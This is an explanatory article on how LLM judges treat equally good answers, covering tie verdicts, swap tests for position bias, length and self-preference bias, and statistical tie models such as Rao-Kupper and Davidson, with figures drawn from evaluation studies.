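# How Automated Judges Treat Equally Good Answers

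## What a tie means and how judges are asked for one

Developers of large language models (LLMs) often use one model to grade the output of others. Researchers call the grading model a judge and the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Judges have taken over much of this work from people because they are faster and far cheaper. A judge usually reads a question and two answers, then reports which answer is better. It is expected to find one answer better, but often neither is.

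*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example. The question asked for a very easy way to clean a showerhead. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended fixing a plastic bag of white vinegar over the showerhead, leaving it to soak (overnight works well) and then running hot water. It also briefly warned about the showerhead's finish. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking also recommended a bag of vinegar, but it specified one or two cups and a soak of an hour or two, and suggested an optional scrub with a toothbrush. The published extract of its answer has no warning about the finish. Either answer gets the showerhead clean, so anyone who had to pick a winner would be choosing based on details such as the warning or the toothbrush.

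### Verdict formats

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees both answers at once. Under forced choice, it must pick either the Claude answer or the Kimi answer. A tie option also lets it say that neither is better. Some researchers use finer scales. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses five steps, from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents a similar five-point scale alongside an eight-point one from early work at Anthropic. Because eight is even, the eight-point scale has no midpoint, so it is still a forced choice.

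*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between having the option to call a tie and using it. An "Equal option" is part of the protocol, while an "Equal verdict" is one judge's choice on one occasion.

The main alternative to pairwise comparison is to show the judge one answer at a time and ask for a score. Two answers then tie if their scores are equal, which depends heavily on how coarse the scores are. Yang and colleagues' scoring gave the Claude answer 9.25 out of 10 and the Kimi answer 9.375. Kimi wins by 0.125, but rounding to whole numbers would make the answers tie at 9. Scores can be coarse even on a wide scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge with a scale of 0 to 100 produced only about 20 distinct values, and 67% of answer pairs received identical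 scores. When the same judge compared 7,000 pairs directly, with a tie option, much of the tying turned out to come from the coarse scores rather than an inability to tell the answers apart.

A judge can also pick a winner between answers it scores almost equally. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an average gap of only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale when GPT-4o-mini scored answers separately, yet the same model still picked winners in pairwise mode, and its choices were often unstable. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in the survey *LLMs-as-Judges*, warn against converting one format into the other because, when the judge sees both answers, one that scored 5 alone may not beat one that scored 4.

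### Judging the pair in both orders

A swap test can show whether the order of the answers influenced the judge's verdict on the showerhead pair, which a single verdict can't. The judge compares the pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the two verdicts together give one of four results.

| Verdict with the Claude answer first | Verdict with the Kimi answer first | Result |
|---|---|---|
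| Claude answer | Claude answer | Consistent winner |
| Claude answer | Kimi answer | Reversal |
| Tie | Kimi answer | Half tie |
| Tie | Tie | Stable tie |

The table shows one example of each outcome. Kimi could also be the consistent winner, and in a reversal the judge could also pick the second slot both times. If the judge is forced to choose, the only possible outcomes are a consistent winner and a reversal.

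Zarei and colleagues point out that when swapping the order of two answers reverses a judge's verdict, at least one of the verdicts must be wrong, because moving an answer doesn't change how good it is. If the answers are equal, both verdicts are wrong. The judge's written reasons may not reveal this. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a case in which GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and praised whichever came first as more detailed and as covering a wider range of topics.

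With graded verdicts, a little algebra separates the judge's preference between the answers from its preference between the slots. *The Format is the Filter* scores each verdict from +2 (first slot much better) to −2 (second slot much better). Let $q$ be the preference for the Claude answer and $b$ the preference for the first slot. With the Claude answer first, the verdict is $v_1 = q + b$; with the order reversed, it is $v_2 = -q + b$. So

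$$q = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{2}.$$

Suppose the judge reports "first slot slightly better" both times. Then $v_1 = v_2 = 1$, so $q = 0$ and $b = 1$. Two tie verdicts give $q = 0$ and $b = 0$. A reversal and a stable tie can therefore produce the same estimate of which answer is better, $q = 0$, and differ only in $b$. The method treats the five verdicts as evenly spaced, and it becomes less accurate near the ends of the scale.

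Position bias is a tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. It usually produces reversals, but a reversal on a single pair doesn't prove it. A judge that flipped a fair coin under forced choice would also produce reversals half the time, split evenly between the slots. Reversals that favor one slot more than the other are better evidence of position bias.

Length bias is a tendency to favor an answer for being longer, apart from what the extra text adds. A judge has this bias if it would like the Kimi answer just as much with the toothbrush tip replaced by a restatement of the vinegar step, but not if it prefers the answer because a toothbrush helps with limescale.

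Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers more than their quality warrants. A strong model may deserve to win many of the comparisons it judges. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly picks the Claude answer, that is therefore stronger evidence of self-preference when the two answers are equally good, as in the showerhead pair, than when the Claude answer is plainly better.

A swap test is good at exposing position bias but nearly useless for detecting length or authorship bias. An answer keeps its length and author when its position changes, so a judge that always prefers the longer answer picks the same winner in both orders. All three biases are more likely to decide the verdict when the quality gap, meaning how much better one answer is than the other, is small.

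### When two answers count as equal

Before calling a verdict on the showerhead pair biased, researchers have to establish that the two answers are equally good. They use several standards for this, and some pairs count as equal under one standard but not under another.

In the strictest sense, a tie means that the two answers are identical. If the judge compares the Claude answer with an exact copy of that answer, a tie is the only correct verdict. Zheng and colleagues found that their judges always returned a tie in this case, so the test is easy, and it is not much like the comparisons people need.

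A looser standard treats two answers as equal if they have the same content in different forms. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) built 400 such pairs by copying an answer and adding source labels or other citation-like decoration to the copy. They also collected pairs in which the decoration differed naturally and asked two annotators to check 200 of these pairs. Both annotators called the answers equivalent in 183 cases, so an "equal" label would be doubtful for the other 17.

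Both answers being correct is a much weaker condition than both being equally good, though many people would settle for it. Zhao and colleagues wrote 100 pairs in which both answers reached the same correct conclusion, but one left out or weakened a necessary step in the supporting evidence. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of them. A tie on such a pair is fine if the judge was asked only which conclusion is correct, but if it was asked which answer is better, a tie misses a difference that people can see.

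Yang and colleagues counted two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points. Two models, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each answer for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, on a scale from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers averaged the two scores. The showerhead answers differ by 0.125 points, so they count as equal. The scores are imprecise, however, because the two models differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, which is more than twice the threshold. Averaging helps, but the rule surely still treats some pairs with a real gap as equal and misses some that are equal. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers, chosen to be hard to separate, into groups of equal quality, and their grouping agreed with the threshold rule on 79.8% of pairs. The pairs this method finds are more carefully called "near ties",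 meaning that the gap is small but may not be zero.

The last standard counts two answers as tied when people can't choose between them. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, uses this standard to study length. Among comparisons that humans labeled a tie and the judge did not, it counts how often the judge chose the longer answer. But whether people label a tie depends on their instructions. The annotators for *Aya Model* (2024), a multilingual language model, had to use tie labels sparingly, "only if you really can't decide". People following that rule might well pick one showerhead answer because it includes the toothbrush tip, while people following a more relaxed rule would have called a tie.

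### What a tie verdict can mean

A tie verdict on the showerhead pair may mean that the answers are equal in quality because they teach the same method and get the same result. It may also mean that their merits offset each other because the warning about the finish is worth about as much as the exact amounts and times. Or the judge may be unable to tell which answer is better. For example, it may be unable to value the warning because it can't determine whether an overnight soak in vinegar damages a nickel finish.

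*Weighting by Tying* (2023), a paper on comparing rankings, distinguishes items that tie because they are equal from items that tie because somebody doesn't know their true relation. When two answers have offsetting merits, whether they are equal depends on how much weight each merit gets. For example, the owner of a nickel-plated showerhead has good reason to prefer the Claude answer, even though the average user is indifferent. A tie from lack of knowledge may disappear once a better-informed judge looks at the pair.

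That last kind of tie can hide a real difference. A tie verdict on two answers that differ in quality is a false tie, and a judge's resolution is its ability to tell such answers apart. Zhao and colleagues count a tie as correct when the answers are equivalent, as reasonable caution when people mostly can't choose between them either, and as a loss of resolution when people reliably see a gap.

A tie also doesn't show whether the answers are good. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) includes a "no preference" verdict partly because both candidates may be equally incorrect. *Aya Model* gave its human annotators separate labels for "Both good" and "Both bad", which seems sensible.

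### The MT-Bench procedure

Much of current practice goes back to Zheng and colleagues' 2023 paper. One of its two benchmarks, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, math and coding. For pairwise comparison, the researchers told the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the answers' order, their length and the assistants' names. The judge wrote a short explanation and then chose A, B or a tie. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders. They declared a winner only if the judge preferred the same answer both times, and counted any disagreement as a tie.

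They described this as the conservative approach, and it is for counting wins, because it excludes any win that depends on the order in which the answers appear. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches readers to mark a disagreement between orders as a tie.

Reading the resulting ties as equal answers is misleading, because their number also depends on the rule for combining verdicts. If 100 swap tests produced 60 consistent winners, 20 reversals, 12 half ties and 8 stable ties, the MT-Bench rule would report 40 ties. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study of filtering training data, counted one win plus one draw as a win, which would leave 28. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* settles disagreements between orders at random, which would leave 8. The tie rate would vary by a factor of five even though the judge's verdicts were the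 same.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives direct evidence that many of these ties have little to do with whether the answers are equally good. It put each pair to a judge four times, using two prompts in both orders, and examined the votes that split two against two. In some splits both prompts favored the same slot, and in others one prompt favored the first slot and the other favored the second. If order had no effect, the two patterns should be about equally common. One judge, a Qwen model running without random sampling, produced 909 splits of the first kind and 19 of the second.

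The rule can also discard correct verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (2026) applied it to the adversarial pairs of LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better, and accuracy fell by 3 to 13 percentage points, depending on the judge. Under the same rule, a stronger prompt produced fewer ties because the judge gave contradictory verdicts less often, so the tie rate depends at least partly on the judge.

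The best-known result of the MT-Bench paper, that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of first-turn comparisons, excludes ties and reversals. When Zheng and colleagues included both and counted reversals as ties, agreement was 66%. Two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time by the first measure and 63% by the second, so GPT-4 still compares well.

### Leaderboards and training data

A leaderboard ranks models by adding up verdicts like these, and false winners don't necessarily cancel out. If two models answer equally well on 60 of 100 questions and split the other 40 evenly, a forced-choice judge with a length bias might give the wordier model 45 of the 60 equal pairs. That model would then win 65 to 35 without being any better. False ties instead shrink a better model's lead.

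Even when a tie is the correct verdict, an analyst has to decide how to count it. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across well-sampled pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models. An analyst can drop those votes or count each as half a win for both sides. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) tried both methods with a standard ranking model that doesn't account for ties, and under both, the predicted wins and losses differed noticeably from the observed ones. A ranking model that gave ties their own probability matched the data closely.

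The consequences are similar in training but harder to see afterwards. Developers collect pairs of answers, label one "chosen" and the other "rejected", and train a model to produce answers like the chosen ones. According to Lambert, a preference label costs about a dollar or more from a person and less than a cent from a frontier model, so judges now supply many of them. Lambert also notes that developers have reduced even finely graded preferences to a binary signal before training on them. The judge would then have to pick a winner from the showerhead pair, and the label would record whatever swayed that choice.

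Such pairs aren't rare. *TODO* (2024), a paper on training with ties, examined UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset of 383,000 pairs scored from GPT-4's feedback, and found identical quality scores in 17% of them, or about 65,000 pairs. Random labels on these pairs would mostly add noise, but Lambert's rule of thumb is that machine-made preference data has low noise and high bias. If the judge favors longer answers, it will favor them in thousands of these pairs, and the trained model will learn to write longer answers.

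## Why a fixed bias changes more verdicts when answers are close

A biased judge can make more wrong choices among close pairs even if its bias is equally strong in every comparison. A small bias can decide between two equally good answers, but it rarely changes the verdict when one answer is far better. A simple statistical model shows how large this effect is and why it is easy to confuse with a bias that does get stronger in close comparisons.

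### The slot bonus

Suppose a judge must choose between answers X and Y. Let $d$ be the quality gap, positive when X is better, and let $b$ be a bonus that the judge gives to whichever answer comes first. The model adds the two and turns the total into a probability with the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at $z = 0$:

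$$P(\text{X wins, X first}) = \sigma(d+b), \qquad P(\text{X wins, X second}) = \sigma(d-b).$$

With $b = 0$, this is the Bradley-Terry model, the standard way of turning pairwise results into scores. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, trace the version with an order effect to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver. Both $d$ and $b$ are in log-odds, so a total of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

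The table sets $b = 1$ and treats every call to the judge as independent. Its last column gives the reversal rate of a judge with no bias.

| Quality gap $d$ | X wins when first | X wins when second | Reversals, $b = 1$ | Reversals, $b = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 61% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 50% | 39% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 29% | 21% |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 13% | 9% |

For equal answers, the first slot wins both times with probability $0.731^2 = 0.534$ and the second slot with probability $0.269^2 = 0.072$, which gives the 61%. At $d = 3$, the first slot wins both times only if X wins in the first slot and loses in the second, which has probability $0.982 \times 0.119 = 0.117$. The second slot wins both times with probability 0.016, for a total of 0.133.

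The bias is the same size in every row, but moving X from second place to first raises its chance of winning by 46 percentage points when the answers are equal and by only 10 points when $d = 3$. The increases differ because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends.

How close two answers are also depends on the judge. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines $d$ as the real difference in quality multiplied by the judge's sensitivity, meaning how strongly quality affects its verdicts. For a judge with a third of the sensitivity, a gap of 3 becomes a gap of 1. With the same slot bonus, that judge would reverse its verdict on 50% of such pairs instead of 13%.

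A bonus of 1 is realistic. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) estimated it for 15 judges and got values from −2.40 (a strong preference for the second slot) to +1.74. But the same judge's bonus seems to vary between studies. They estimated +0.05 for Claude Haiku 4.5, while *BayesJudge* (2026) reports −2.35 for the same model on SummEval, a benchmark of machine-written summaries. GPT-4o-mini favored the second slot in both papers, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* the first answer won the majority of its votes on 72% of questions. A "fixed" bias should therefore mean a bias that is the same for all pairs under a given prompt and task.

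### Telling noise from bias

For equal answers, the slot bonus in the table raises the reversal rate only from 50%, the coin-flip level, to 61%, even though it gives the first slot 73% of the wins. The unbiased judge's reversals also become rarer as the gap between answers grows, falling from 50% to 9%. Noise alone would therefore make judges reverse more often on close pairs, so that pattern is not by itself evidence of position bias.

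A reversal rate well above 50% rules out plain noise. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) considers a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability $p$ on each call, regardless of order. This judge reverses with probability $2p(1-p)$, which can't exceed 50%, even if $p$ varies between pairs. Google's Gemma 2, one of the judges tested, reversed on 78.8% of pairs, so the order of the answers must have affected its choices. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 reversed on 42.1%, which could be noise, a mild position bias or both. In the slot-bonus model, the reversal rate for a pair passes 50% only when the bonus is larger than the quality gap, so this test misses a lot of real bias.

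The model also shows why a lopsided split between the slots is better evidence than a large number of reversals. The ratio of first-slot reversals to second-slot reversals is

$$\frac{\sigma(d+b)\,[1-\sigma(d-b)]}{[1-\sigma(d+b)]\,\sigma(d-b)} = e^{d+b} \cdot e^{-(d-b)} = e^{2b}.$$

Among pairs where the same slot wins in both orders, the quality gap cancels out of the ratio of wins for one slot to wins for the other. With $b = 1$, that ratio is 7.4 to 1 both for equal answers and at $d = 3$, though reversals are much rarer at $d = 3$. For an unbiased judge, it is 1 to 1 at every gap. Liu and colleagues use this cancellation to estimate each judge's bonus from swapped pairs. Judges can differ widely on this measure: among such pairs in *BayesJudge*, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot 794 times and the first slot once, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash split 68 to 38.

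This works for a collection of pairs. For a single pair, the remedy is to repeat the call many times in each order. If X wins 37 of 50 calls when it is first and 37 of 50 when it is second, the judge prefers X and the order doesn't matter. If X wins 37 when first but only 13 when second, the judge prefers the first slot and has no preference between the answers. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the log-odds of X winning in first and second place, the preference for X is $d = (\ell_1+\ell_2)/2$ and the bias toward the first slot is $b = (\ell_1-\ell_2)/2$.

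Repeating the call in only one order increases the bias's effect on the verdict, because a majority vote averages out the noise but not the bias. If the judge has a slot bonus of 1 and the answers are equal, a single call picks the first slot 73% of the time, but a majority vote over 11 calls in the same order picks it 95% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* recommends about 11 calls, but with the order randomized. Its two judges disagreed with their own majority verdict on 13.6% of calls on average. The calls mixed both orders, so that figure may include some position effect as well as noise.

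Researchers also learn little from repeating a comparison when they run a judge without random sampling, since it will nearly always give the same verdict. In the extreme case, a judge that picks the side with the higher total reverses its verdict on every pair whose quality gap is smaller than the bonus from its fixed bias, and on no others. A judge can still be uncertain when its verdicts don't vary. When Xu and colleagues read a judge's probabilities from its output scores, the chance of picking the first answer was between 20% and 80% for 43% of pairs.

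### Constant bias or growing bias

If judges' verdicts turn out to depend on the slot mostly in near ties, there are two possible explanations. The constant-bias hypothesis is that $b$ is the same for every pair but changes more verdicts in near ties, where the quality gap is often too small to outweigh it. The growing-bias hypothesis is that $b$ increases as the quality gap shrinks, perhaps because a judge with no other basis for choosing uses the slot as a tie-breaker.

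A constant bias makes the better answer lose a few clear comparisons, which could change the rankings on a close leaderboard. A bias that exists only in near ties would disappear if evaluators could identify those pairs and exclude them.

Researchers who study human perception have also had to choose between constant and growing bias, because people show order effects when they judge which of two stimuli is stronger. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, describe observers who guess when they are uncertain and whose guesses favor one response. This is a form of growing bias, since it occurs only within a zone of uncertainty. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* compared such a model with one in which the observer's criterion shifts by a constant amount. Across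 19 sets of data with significant decision bias, the constant shift fitted better in all but one, and in all 19 when the other model had a symmetrical zone of uncertainty. This is a reason to take constant bias seriously as the default, but the data came from people making clockwise-or-counterclockwise judgments, and a language model reading two essays may behave quite differently.

The two hypotheses can make the same predictions for equal answers, so only pairs with a real gap can distinguish them. Suppose the bonus is 1 at $d = 0$. If it is still 1 at $d = 3$, then 1,000 swap tests at that gap should give about 117 reversals for the first slot and 16 for the second. If it has faded to zero, they should give about 45 for each. The difference shows more clearly in the split between the slots than in the total, which falls only from 133 to 90.

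Researchers therefore need verdicts in both orders from one judge under one prompt, at several sizes of quality gap, including gaps that are clear but not enormous. They can then estimate $b$ separately at each size. Similar estimates at every size support a constant bias, while estimates that fall as the gap widens support a bias that grows as the answers get closer. The gap has to be measured by a standard outside the judge, since the judge's own scores could carry the same biases as its verdicts. Ideally, researchers would keep the questions the same and degrade one answer step by step. Otherwise the close pairs might also be longer or more difficult, and those features could explain the change in bias.

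Measuring bias in percentage points can make this comparison misleading. The bias in the table is constant, but it moves X's chance of winning by 46 points at one end and 10 at the other, so it would seem to grow in a plot of the percentages. When the gap is very large, the effect is also hard to measure. At $d = 6$, the same bonus changes the win rate by less than one point, and detecting that would take thousands of calls.

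Identical answers need their own category. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) uses "dark current" for a verdict other than a tie on two identical inputs, and tests for it separately from pairs with a real difference. It warns that pooling the two can make a failure in an edge case look like a general property of the judge. Calling a tie on identical answers also doesn't show that a judge is free of position bias, because it may recognize an exact copy yet still choose by position when two different answers are equally good.

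Across four datasets, Liu and colleagues found that adding a constant slot bonus for each judge reduced the model's prediction error on new questions (measured by log loss) by 14–23%. But they compared this only with a model that had no bonus, so the result doesn't show whether the bonus is constant. A bonus that shrinks as the gap between the answers grows might have predicted even better.

### Adding a tie verdict

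The Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties. Statisticians have two classic ways of adding them, and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning behind both in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* before using them to build training losses.

Rao and Kupper (1967) started from perception. A judge whose senses aren't sharp enough to notice a small difference will declare a tie, so they introduced a threshold $\alpha \geq 0$ that the perceived difference has to clear:

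$$P(\text{X wins}) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{Y wins}) = \sigma(-d-\alpha),$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha).$$

Davidson (1970) wanted ties to leave the odds between the two winners alone, so that X still beats Y $e^d$ times as often as Y beats X. He also made the tie probability proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product. With a parameter $\nu \geq 0$ that controls how common ties are, this gives

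$$P(\text{X wins}) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu}.$$

Y wins with the remaining probability. Both models reduce to Bradley-Terry when their tie parameter is zero, and in both, ties become rarer as the gap grows.

This worked example follows Chen and colleagues in setting the parameters so that equal answers tie half the time, which requires $\alpha = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$ and $\nu = 1$.

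| Model and quality gap | X wins | Tie | Y wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, $d = 0$ | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Davidson, $d = 0$ | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Rao-Kupper, $d = 3$ | 87% | 11% | 2% |
| Davidson, $d = 3$ | 67% | 30% | 3% |

The models make the same predictions for equal answers, but their predictions of how often a judge misses a large gap differ by a factor of almost three. Fitting a tie model only to near ties is therefore little help in predicting how many false ties will occur when the gap is larger.

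The slot bonus replaces $d$ with $d+b$ when X is first and with $d-b$ when it is second. With two equal answers, $b = 1$ and the Rao-Kupper threshold above, the first slot wins about 48% of calls, the second slot wins 11%, and the judge calls a tie in 42%. If the two calls in a swap test are independent, 17% of tests end in a stable tie, 49% in a half tie, 24% in a reversal and 10% in a consistent winner. The right result, a stable tie, is thus fairly uncommon even for a judge that has only a moderate bias and often calls ties.

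A tie option could also help separate the two hypotheses. If a judge follows the slot only when it is undecided, and reports those cases as ties, the winners it still names should show little preference for either slot. If the bias is constant, the named winners should still favor the first slot, by 48 to 11 in this example. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana propose a third, "undecided" response for human observers for much the same reason. The test depends on the judge using the tie option when it is undecided, which is not guaranteed.

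Both formulas use one tie parameter for all pairs, which is probably too simple. When *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* applied them to human votes on Chatbot Arena, the errors on tie outcomes exceeded 10%. Letting the parameter vary between pairs of chatbots cut those errors by a factor of about 100. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) allows similar variation between individual features of a text. In its model, a judge is less likely to mention a feature when two texts barely differ on it, and each feature has its own baseline chance of being mentioned.

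### What a swap can and can't separate

Judging a pair in both orders separates position from quality, as the formulas for $d$ and $b$ show. Cai and colleagues prove a more general condition under which the data determine both. If comparisons connect all the answers, judging one pair in both orders satisfies it. A loop in which each pair appears only once can also satisfy it. If X goes first against Y, Y against Z, and Z against X, the qualities cancel and the three log-odds add up to $3b$. But if a developer always puts its new model first and compares it only with baselines in second place, there is no such loop, and the developer cannot tell the slot bonus from extra quality.

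Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts doesn't fully undo the bias. Take a judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time. If X is better by $d = 1$, X wins 96% of calls when shown first and 23% when shown second, for an average of 60%. Without the slot bonus, it would have won 73%. The average still favors the better answer, but it makes the pair look closer than it is. Liu and colleagues show that, for small gaps, such a judge appears to have only about 36% of its true sensitivity. On the MT-Bench data, their model ranked Anthropic's claude-v1 above GPT-4 without a slot term, but adding the term put GPT-4 first, in agreement with human votes.

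Length bias is harder to separate from quality than position bias, because an answer keeps its length when the order is swapped. Let X be the longer answer and let $c$ be the bonus the judge gives it for length. The log-odds of X winning are $d + c + b$ when it is first and $d + c - b$ when it is second. Suppose X wins 88% of calls when first and 50% when second. Then $b = 1$ and $d + c = 1$. We would see these win rates whether X is better by 1 with no length bonus, the answers are equal and the bonus is 1, or X is worse by 1 and the bonus is 2.

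Xu and colleagues prove that adding more answers and comparisons can't fix this. If each answer $i$ has its own quality $\theta_i$ and a fixed feature $x_i$, such as length, the verdicts depend on them only through $\theta_i + c\,x_i$. Adding $\delta x_i$ to every answer's quality and subtracting $\delta$ from $c$ therefore leaves the predictions unchanged. They checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts by changing the length coefficient and refitting the qualities each time. The fit didn't change, even when they increased the number of comparisons 26-fold. They acknowledge that the mathematics is old, but argue that people report "debiased" scores from such models as though the data had determined the length bias, when an assumption did.

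Corrections for length usually assume that length is uncorrelated with quality. This assumption worked well on a benchmark where empty elaboration was added to answers regardless of quality. For five biased judges, correcting for elaboration raised the average share of the five best answers recovered from 61% to 85%, while swapping the order and taking a majority vote left it at 61%. On SummEval, where longer summaries tend to be better, the same kind of correction lowered recovery from 52% to 43%.

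Authorship creates the same ambiguity. For a single judge, whether it wrote an answer is a fixed feature of that answer, so swapping can't separate a preference for its own writing from real quality. Adding judges from other developers can help, because an answer written by one judge was not written by another. But Liu and colleagues prove that the ambiguity remains if all the judges and answers come from only two model families. For example, if each family supplies one judge and one answer, and both judges split their verdicts evenly, the answers may be equal and the judges fair. Or the first family's answer may be better by 1, with its own judge marking it down by 1 and the rival judge favoring its own family by 1. A judge from a third family, with no leaning toward either of the other two, would distinguish these cases by picking the first family's answer 50% of the time in the first case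 and 73% in the second.

To measure length bias, Xu and colleagues wrote the same content twice, once tersely and once with elaboration, and gave both versions the same quality score in the model. This sets $d = 0$, so the preference that remains after a swap is the length bonus. They could measure the bias in every set they tried, and more pairs gave a more precise estimate. The method assumes that the elaboration adds no value, which is reasonable for the empty clauses they added but would be wrong for the toothbrush tip in the showerhead answer.

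## Observed reversals and the measured quality gap

The most direct way to learn whether position bias concentrates in close comparisons is to run swap tests on many pairs and see which verdicts reverse. Researchers have done this since 2023 and usually report more reversals when the answers are close in quality. Closeness in quality is hard to measure, however. Some studies use the judge's own scores, and the largest study uses the same verdicts it is meant to explain.

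### Fifteen judges on 22 tasks

The largest study is *Judging the Judges* by Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), which shares its main title with the 2026 paper on LLMBar mentioned earlier. It ran swap tests with 15 judges on two benchmarks. On MT-Bench, the judges compared answers from 30 models with those of the open model Vicuna-13B, on eight tasks of ten questions each. On DevBench, a software-design benchmark, they compared answers from ten models with human answers, on 14 tasks of eight questions each. Judging each pair in both orders takes 7,040 judgments per judge, which would be 105,600 for 15 judges. Seven more judges in the appendix bring the total to 154,880, which probably explains the abstract's "over 150,000".

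The 15 judges date from 2023 and 2024 and range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-mini and Llama 3.3. The appendix adds a few from 2025, such as Llama 4 Scout. Most of the answers came from models released in 2023.

The study has three measures. For repetition stability, the judge sees an identical prompt three times, and the score is the share of runs that gave its most common verdict. Position consistency is the share of swap tests in which the verdict survives the swap. Preference fairness shows the direction of the changes, from −1 (every test favors the first slot) to 1 (every test favors the second). Its published formula looks complicated, because it multiplies the number of changes toward each slot by that slot's share of all changes and then subtracts. But if $r_1$ changes favor the first slot and $r_2$ favor the second, the formula reduces to

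$$\frac{r_2^2 - r_1^2}{r_1 + r_2} = r_2 - r_1.$$

After rescaling, preference fairness is therefore the share of swap tests that favor the second slot minus the share that favor the first.

A judge that flipped a coin between two options would still average a repetition stability of 0.75 over three runs, so the measure is easy to overrate. A more useful figure is how often two identical calls disagree, which is at most $2(1-S)$ for a judge with stability $S$. If order had no effect, swapping the answers would change the verdict no more often than rerunning the same prompt. The table makes this comparison for six judges on MT-Bench and gives preference fairness on both benchmarks.

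| Judge | Repetition stability | Changes on a rerun (at most) | Changes after a swap | Fairness, MT-Bench | Fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 6% | 18% | 0.02 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 8% | 18% | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 8% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 10% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.97 | 6% | 38% | 0.23 | 0.03 |
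| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 22% | 43% | 0.18 | 0.75 |

Swapping the order of the answers changed these judges' verdicts roughly two to six times as often as rerunning could have. The rerun figures come from a sample of the questions, but the differences are large enough to show that order affected the verdicts.

GPT-4's verdict changed on 18% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers were swapped, and the changes split almost evenly, with about 10% of pairs favoring the second slot and 8% the first. A constant slot bonus can't explain this, because it would have to be close to zero to give such an even split, and then swaps would change verdicts about as often as reruns do. GPT-4 must have favored the first slot on some pairs and the second on others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also balanced on MT-Bench, but it leaned toward the second slot on DevBench.

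Shi and colleagues then compared position consistency with the quality gap. For each judge, candidate model and task, they computed the candidate's win rate against the fixed opponent, counting every tie and every inconsistent pair as half a win, and defined the gap as the win rate's distance from 50%. For every judge, consistency was lowest when the win rate was near 50% and rose toward both extremes. In a regression on the MT-Bench data, removing the gap worsened the fit about as much as removing the judge's identity. The researchers concluded that answers of similar quality are harder to judge, which makes position bias more likely.

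### Why the measured gap depends on consistency

The conclusion is plausible, but this gap can't establish it. Suppose a judge runs $n$ swap tests under forced choice. Model X is the consistent winner in $W_X$ of them, model Y in $W_Y$, and the other $R$ are reversals. Position consistency is

$$C = \frac{W_X + W_Y}{n}.$$

Because each reversal counts as half a win, X's win rate is $(W_X + R/2)/n$. Its distance from one half is the measured gap:

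$$g = \left|\frac{W_X + R/2}{n} - \frac{1}{2}\right| = \frac{|W_X - W_Y|}{2n} \leq \frac{W_X + W_Y}{2n} = \frac{C}{2}.$$

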